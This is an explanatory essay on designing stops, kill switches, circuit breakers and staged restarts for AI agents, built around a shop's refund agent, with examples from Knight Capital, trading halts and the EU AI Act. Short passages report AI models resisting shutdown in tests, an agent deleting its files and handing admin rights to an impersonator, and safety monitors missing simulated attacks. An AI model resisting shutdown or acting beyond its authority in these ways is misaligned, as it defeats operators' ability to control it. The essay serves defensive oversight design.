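Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars more information about regional outages so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the number of confirmation requests in the next power cut, but people will then catch fewer of the cars' mistakes. The extra information would also do little in a flood or another event that many cars can't handle on their own. Operators should therefore limit how many vehicles can wait for help at the same time, and plan where the others will park.

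### A ladder of states for an agent

A software agent can have several states between normal operation and "off". The shop could use four:

| State | What the refund agent may do | Most it could wrongly pay in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced scope | Pay claims up to $25 and queue the rest | $25,000 |
| Draft for approval | Propose decisions for staff to approve | $30,000 |
| Read-only | Look up orders and sort claims, but not pay or contact anyone | Nothing |
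| Full halt | Nothing | Nothing |

The figures assume 1,000 claims an hour and, for drafts, five reviewers who spend two minutes on each claim and approve everything up to $200. In the worst case, human approval would allow slightly larger losses than the $25 limit. Reviewers who read carefully would do much better, but the experiments on approval fatigue suggest that the shop shouldn't count on this. Even in read-only mode, the agent sends customers' data to the company that runs its model, so a suspected data leak calls for a full halt.

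Software should usually be able to move the agent to a more restricted state without asking anyone, because losses continue while it waits for an answer. Google's Actus already does this by sending an agent's action to a person for approval when it detects a high risk. But holding actions as drafts for approval works only if staff have time to review them, which was the problem with Waymo's requests for confirmation. The harness could switch the agent to read-only when more than 75 drafts are waiting, since 75 would take five reviewers half an hour.

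An automatic full halt is acceptable for an agent that issues refunds but may not be for one that is moving traffic between groups of servers. Halting halfway could leave both groups unable to handle their traffic. Unless an attacker has taken control of the agent, it would be better to let it finish or reverse the move and have a person decide whether to halt the agent.

A person should nearly always decide when to restore the agent's powers. The measurement that triggered the restriction may look normal only because the agent has stopped acting. For example, the number of wrong payments falls to zero when the agent can't make any payments. A member of staff should confirm that someone has found and fixed the cause, then restore payments in one cell before the others. If the cause was harmless and temporary, such as a slow database, the shop could let the agent resume automatically once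 the database recovers.

### Halting refunds or queuing them

Once the agent stops paying claims, the shop can either turn customers away until the agent is working again or accept new claims and hold them in a queue.

Turning customers away is easier for the shop because no backlog builds up, but it puts most of the burden on customers. They have to come back later, and someone who applies on the last day of the 30-day limit could lose a refund because of the shop's fault. Some may ask their bank to reverse the original payment, which often means a fee for the shop.

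If the shop queues claims and records when each one arrived, nobody misses the deadline. Customers still wait for their money, and staff have to deal with their complaints. A six-hour stop would leave 6,000 claims in the queue, worth about $240,000. New refunds use $40,000 of the $50,000 hourly cap, which leaves $10,000 an hour for old claims, so clearing the queue would take 24 hours. The shop could raise the cap to go faster, but that would weaken a safeguard while the shop has little evidence that the repair worked.

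Queuing is usually better, but even a queue may be too cautious for a small fault. If 3% of refunds are wrong, stopping the agent for an hour saves the shop $1,200 but delays 970 valid refunds, a saving of about $1.24 for each customer who has to wait. Blocking only the kind of claim the agent gets wrong would be fairer, if staff can identify it. If the agent is paying every claim at the $200 cap, the shop could lose up to $50,000 an hour before the hourly cap blocks further payments, so stopping the agent is clearly justified.

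The shop saves money while its customers wait, so it has little incentive to restart the agent quickly. A useful limit from the hazard analysis is that every valid claim must lead to a payment or reach a human within two days. This limit should still apply while the agent is stopped.

### Can people take over?

Staff can take over the agent's work only if there are enough of them. At two minutes per claim, 1,000 claims an hour would take 33 people working without a break. A team of five could decide 150 an hour, so after six hours 5,100 claims would still be waiting. If the agent then returned to handle new claims, the team would need another 34 hours to clear the old ones. Few companies would pay dozens of people to stand by for a rare fault, so during a long stop, staff could realistically handle only the urgent claims.

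They also need to do the work well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks while taking away the practice they need to perform them. Later evidence partly supports this. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

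Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the centres adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

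Deciding refunds is probably more like the pilots' mental tasks than like hand-flying. The shop could keep its staff in practice by having them decide a random sample of claims before they see the agent's answer. The shop needs such a sample anyway to measure the agent's error rate.

Even skilled staff can struggle with the handover. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), a technical specification on controlling AI systems, warns that transferring control has costs and can create uncertainty for both the system and the person taking over. Someone who takes over a half-finished claim first has to find out whether the customer has already received the money. The specification says the transfer should be carefully designed and describes ways to test it. The shop could test its own handover by pausing the agent for an hour on a quiet morning and counting how many claims staff decide correctly.

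### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's credit, to keep logs. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". They must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output.

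The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties and the logging rules to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, partly because the supporting standards were late. For machinery, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to a separate regulation, to apply by August 2028.

Article 14 doesn't define a safe state, so companies have to define one for each system. A European standard on human oversight may help. The contents list of the draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by the German standards body DIN, includes clauses on moving to a safe state, the time available to react, overload, and cases where people cannot intervene in real time. Waymo's backlog shows why overload and reaction time matter. Public consultation on the draft ended on 7 October 2026, and the final text may change.

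Systems developed to a harmonised standard get a legal presumption of conformity once the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Until then, following the standard won't make compliance easier to prove, but companies can use interim guidance, such as that from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. Methods for testing compliance were also still being developed when *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) appeared.

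*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German technology association VDE, notes that an organisation using such a system must itself suspend use if risks arise. A bank that suspends its credit-scoring system will therefore need enough trained staff to assess urgent applications, and a queue for the rest.

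## Carrying out a stop

Once the shop has chosen a safe state, it still has to get the agent there. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, describe a kill switch as a way to rapidly shut down processes that people believe are contributing to a harmful event. The name suggests a single act, but a stop has six steps, and each can fail in its own way:

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
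|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A measurement or a person signals danger | The warning goes to people who don't read it |
| Decision | Someone chooses what to stop | Staff wait for a manager's permission |
| Delivery | The command takes effect | The command has to pass through the faulty system |
| Work in progress | Staff or software abort, finish or roll back each unfinished job | The shop pays a customer twice |
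| Confirmation | Staff check that all activity has ended | The screen shows "cancelled" while a scheduled job is still waiting |
| Restart | Staff bring the agent back in stages | The agent resumes with the same fault |

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty program, and the program's trades in that time cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the incident in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

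The program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the firm moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, but didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight began replacing the Power Peg code with a new feature, which reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to update one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

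From 8:01 on the morning of the launch, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without its counter, so it kept sending orders for shares it had already bought or sold. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

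Knight's engineers looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. This rollback made the problem worse because the old version was the dangerous one, although rolling back is usually a sensible response to a bad release. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have been safer because it didn't require a correct diagnosis. The SEC concluded that the staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

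Several controls could have stopped the trading much earlier. Knight didn't compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which would have shown millions going out for 212 coming in. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced the limit. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening but couldn't quickly trace them, because the account mixed trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

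### The rules on trading limits and kill functions

Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The rule, 15c3-5, requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have the wrong price or size, or look like duplicates. Brokers must also review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

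The US rule doesn't specifically require a kill switch, although WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advises brokers to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 explicitly requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue they use. They must also be able to identify the algorithm, trader or client behind each order.

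Cancelling orders would not have reversed Knight's 4 million completed trades, and SMARS would have kept sending new orders unless something also blocked them. An enforced limit would have done more, because it takes effect before a trade happens, without anyone having to decide. The shop's hourly cap on refunds works the same way.

### Automatic triggers

A software circuit breaker controls a program's calls to another service. Like a closed electrical switch, which lets current flow, a closed breaker lets calls through. It also counts failures, and after too many it opens and rejects every call. After a set time, it becomes half-open and lets a few test calls through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

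Engineers designed circuit breakers for services that crash or slow down. A breaker that counted errors from the shop's payment service would stay closed while the agent paid invalid claims, because every payment would go through. The shop needs a breaker that counts the money paid out. Ordinary refunds come to about $3,300 every five minutes, so the shop could set the breaker to open at $6,000 in any five minutes. If an update made the agent pay every claim at the $200 cap, the breaker would open after about a minute, by which time the faulty version would have paid about $3,300. But if the agent wrongly paid 3% of claims, the total would hardly change and the breaker would stay closed.

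Triggers that depend on judging an agent's behaviour are less reliable. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic tested its monitoring system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The system missed half of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the result probably doesn't show how often the system would miss ordinary misbehaviour.

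A watchdog stops a system unless it keeps receiving a signal that all is well, whereas a circuit breaker stops it only when there is evidence of trouble. Many trains have a watchdog that applies the brakes if the driver stops responding. The shop could do the same with a payment permission that expires every five minutes. A separate monitor would renew it only after checking the agent's recent payments. If the monitor crashed or lost its connection, the agent could make about 83 more payments at its normal rate, worth at most $16,700.

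The harness shouldn't renew the permission merely because the agent is running. With a watchdog, a fault in the monitor also stops a healthy agent. A permission that lasts longer would reduce these false stops but allow more payments after a real fault.

Staff who have decided to stop the agent shouldn't have to wait for a permission to expire. The system in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) checks its kill switch before authorising each action, so a stop takes effect at the next action. This check has to be fast because it delays every request. The paper also warns that operators hesitate to use a slow kill switch.

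### Trading halts and the magnet effect

Stock exchanges are the best-studied example of automatic stops. US exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, they close for the day. IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers* (2020) records four halts at the 7% threshold in March 2020.

Critics fear a magnet effect, in which traders hurry to sell before a trading halt and so make it more likely. MIT Sloan describes a model that predicts this effect. Investors can't adjust their holdings in response to news during a halt, so the prospect of one changes how they trade beforehand. In the model, prices become more volatile near the threshold, and the chance of a halt rises faster and faster.

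China's experience in January 2016 seems to support the theory. Its new rules halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and for the rest of the day after 7%. Within four trading days, the market had reached both thresholds twice and lost more than 10%, and the authorities suspended the rules. But share prices might have fallen sharply without them.

The evidence for a magnet effect in March 2020 is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observes that price falls appeared to accelerate towards the 7% threshold, but a panic could cause that even with no halt in prospect. *Circuit breakers and market quality* found from detailed trading records that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. It also found that, on average, selling pressure eased and trading costs fell afterwards. The study appears on the website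 of the World Federation of Exchanges, whose members operate such halts, but trading records are more direct evidence than the speed of price falls.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also concludes that the 2020 halts helped overall, mainly by encouraging people to buy the stocks that had fallen most. But volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading reopened.

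How the thresholds were set may explain some of the disagreement. In China, a further fall of two percentage points after the first halt closed the market for the day, so traders had a strong reason to sell quickly. In the US, the next threshold was six points away and would only have triggered another short pause. A magnet effect therefore seems possible, but the American evidence doesn't show that it is inevitable.

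This is less of a risk for the shop. Customers might rush to claim early in the hour if they knew about the hourly cap, but the shop, unlike an exchange, doesn't have to publish its limits. It also queues claims once it reaches the cap, so customers who arrive late still get their money.

### Who can press the button

People may notice dangers that no automatic trigger covers, but they don't always act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man caught in an escalator at a Boston-area station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use these buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One case doesn't prove that the campaign worked, but it suggests that staff need to know in advance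 that they are allowed and expected to stop a machine.

At Google, engineers can use a "red button" in Actus, the software that checks and carries out its agents' actions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list three uses for it:

- Pausing every agent action in progress. This is the fastest option but can leave a repair half finished.
- Blocking new actions, so that agents can finish only what they have already started.
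- Revoking permission for autonomous action across the whole fleet. Agents can still propose repairs, but people have to approve them.

For the refund agent, blocking new payments would usually be enough, because each payment takes only seconds. Revoking its autonomy would send every claim to staff, who couldn't keep up.

Whoever is on duty at the shop should be able to pause the agent without asking a manager. A mistaken 15-minute pause would delay about 250 claims, while waiting 15 minutes for approval during a serious fault could cost $50,000, the whole hourly cap. OpenAI told the US Congress in September 2026 that its staff had 30 minutes to verify an alert about a misaligned model, and that it was working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Checking first makes sense when a false stop would do serious harm, but the shop can pause its agent first and investigate afterwards.

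The shop still has to verify who is giving the command. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. The stop command should require a staff login and only pause the agent. Deleting data or handing over control should need separate permission.

When a system threatens the public, someone outside the company may need the authority to order a stop. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Perez examined 40 laws and other governance documents on AI and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven.

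### Getting the command through

If the stop command goes through the agent's own task queue, a flood of tasks can delay it. If staff have to log in through the server that has failed, they may not be able to send the command. The shop needs a separate route, such as a direct connection to the payment service that lets staff revoke the agent's credentials. Google's red button is similarly separate from the agent that proposes repairs. Staff also need a second route in case the control software fails.

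Cutting a data centre's grid supply may not stop an AI system running there. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection but kept running on backup power. It concludes that US authorities could not legally cut an AI system's power fast enough in an emergency, and might struggle to find the right building.

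In some tests, including those in *ShutdownMod* (2026), AI models have resisted being shut down. A stop must therefore work without the model's cooperation. For example, the payment service can reject the refund agent's credentials, which blocks further refunds even if the model ignores a message telling it to stop.

The command should also be able to stop one part of a service without stopping the rest. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, the company couldn't separate users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft division, offers finer control. According to Axios, it can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account by blocking the credentials involved. The shop could stop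 one cell, or only refunds for lamps, if it knows where the fault is.

### Abort, finish or roll back

When the shop stops its agent, some claims will be partly complete. If each claim takes 30 seconds, about eight are in progress at any moment. The best way to handle them depends on how far each one has got:

| State of the claim | Abort | Finish | Roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is still deciding | Put the claim back in the queue | Risky if the agent's decisions are faulty | Nothing to reverse |
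| The harness has ordered payment but has no reply | Leaves it unclear whether the customer has the money | Look up the payment by its idempotency key and record the result | Cancel the payment if the service still can |
| The customer has the money but no email | The customer gets an unexplained payment | Send a standard email without using the model | Try to recover the money only if staff find the claim invalid |

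The right way to stop also depends on the reason for stopping. If the model's supplier has an outage, ordinary software can finish payments that the agent has already approved. If an attacker may control the agent, the shop should abort everything it can and hold recent payments for review.

The agent may also have started work that continues without it. Suppose it launched three helper agents to process a lamp recall and scheduled 120 payments, totaling $4,800, for midnight. If staff stop only the main agent before then, the helpers may keep working, and the scheduler will still send the payments. To prevent this, the harness should list every helper, scheduled job and credential that comes from each task.

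Revoking the main agent's credential should also invalidate every credential it has passed on, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recommends. But stopping every helper can interrupt legitimate work. If one helper handles both the recall and ordinary returns, the shop should withdraw the helper's permission for the recall and let it continue with the returns.

### Confirming that activity has ended

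A message that the agent has stopped is weak evidence that it has. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. In every one, at least one kind of action could still take effect after the framework reported the run cancelled. For the refund agent, that action might be one payment of up to $200, but a coding agent could delete a database.

Five of the frameworks can pause for human approval before an action, and all five had a more serious fault. If an agent proposed two actions at once, pausing one didn't stop the other, so a refund could go out while a manager was still deciding. Khan ran four models on tasks chosen to provoke this fault, and it occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more ordinary customer-service tasks, models usually made changes one at a time, so the fault would probably be much rarer in practice.

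Khan also built a gate, outside the frameworks, that every action must pass through. It blocked all the unwanted actions in the same 1,200 runs and delayed each action by about a millisecond. The gate offers no protection if an agent can bypass it. Temporal, a durable-execution system, avoided repeating completed actions after a restart but didn't prevent the other failures, so saving an agent's progress doesn't replace a gate.

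Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set a stricter standard for confirming that a task has stopped. They give each authorisation a version number. To stop a task, the system retires the current number, and every service that can act for the task must then refuse requests with that number. The system must also account for messages in transit, since two services can each look idle while a payment order is on its way from one to the other.

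The check can return stopped, not stopped or indeterminate. If a service doesn't reply, the result is indeterminate, however long staff wait. In a small set of simulated runs, an already scheduled action still took effect after a cancellation alone, but not once the services refused the old number. The method needs every service to cooperate. If an outside company offers no way to check or block its pending work, the result will always be indeterminate.

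In a simpler version, the shop's staff could confirm that the payment service rejects the agent's credentials, check the service's records for new payments, and go through the list of helpers and scheduled jobs. At 1,000 refunds an hour, a minute without a payment would happen by chance only about once in 17 million minutes, if claims arrived at random. Such a minute is therefore strong evidence that ordinary processing has stopped, but it doesn't rule out a job scheduled to run later.

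### Restarting in stages

Before restarting, staff should discard any approvals the faulty agent made but didn't carry out, and have the repaired agent decide those claims again. The agent should also get new credentials, in case someone copied the old ones or a forgotten helper is still using them. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that NVIDIA's OpenShell, software for running agents in isolation, issues new credentials at each restart and invalidates the old ones.

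The shop could then let one cell handle claims, like a circuit breaker in its half-open state, while staff check every decision before payment. Twenty claims would probably expose an agent that pays everything. But an agent that still got 3% of decisions wrong would have a 54% chance of getting through all 20 without a mistake, assuming independent errors. With 100 claims, that chance falls to 5%. One cell would process 100 claims in about 48 minutes, and checking them at two minutes each would take over three hours of staff time.

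Anthropic also restored Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in stages, ending on 1 July 2026, after training a filter to block the method shown to bypass their safeguards. Perez points out that existing rules barely cover this step. None of the 40 documents fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when a system may resume.

### Testing the stop

The tianpan.co engineering blog post *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026) argues that companies check that they have a kill switch but rarely time it. The useful figure is the time from the start of the fault to the last harmful action. Suppose the shop runs a drill in a test copy of its service with the automatic breaker turned off. Staff take five minutes to notice the fault and four to get a manager's approval. The command takes one minute to arrive, and payments continue for another two. In a real fault with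 every claim paid at the cap, those 12 minutes would cost up to $40,000. Letting staff act without approval would save about $13,300 of that, far more than speeding up the command could.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) counts the commands an agent issues after it is told to halt. The shop should instead count the payments that go through, because a blocked command does no harm. In drills, it should also replace the model with a simple program that keeps ordering payments after the stop, since a cooperative model might make a broken switch appear to work. Some drills should include a scheduled job, a helper agent or the loss of the usual login system.

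If false alarms from the automatic breaker stopped the agent for 20 minutes every week, they would delay about 17,300 refunds a year. Suppose that once a year the breaker also stopped a serious fault after one minute, when staff would have needed an hour. With the hourly cap in place, that would save up to about $46,700, so the breaker would be worth having if each delayed refund cost the shop less than about $2.70 in complaints and lost business.

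No company appears to have published a timed drill from 2025 or 2026 in which it halted a live AI agent. The closest example is QGTM's *Kill-Switch Fire Drill* (2026), from a small trading software project, which reports passing 19 automated tests in 0.87 seconds. The tests checked, for instance, that larger losses led to tighter limits and that the software never loosened those limits by itself. They didn't measure how long it would take to stop real trading. RAND, a US research organisation, has run exercises in which participants play senior US officials responding to an AI crisis. Participants practise deciding how to respond, but they don't have to deliver a command or confirm that a system has stopped.
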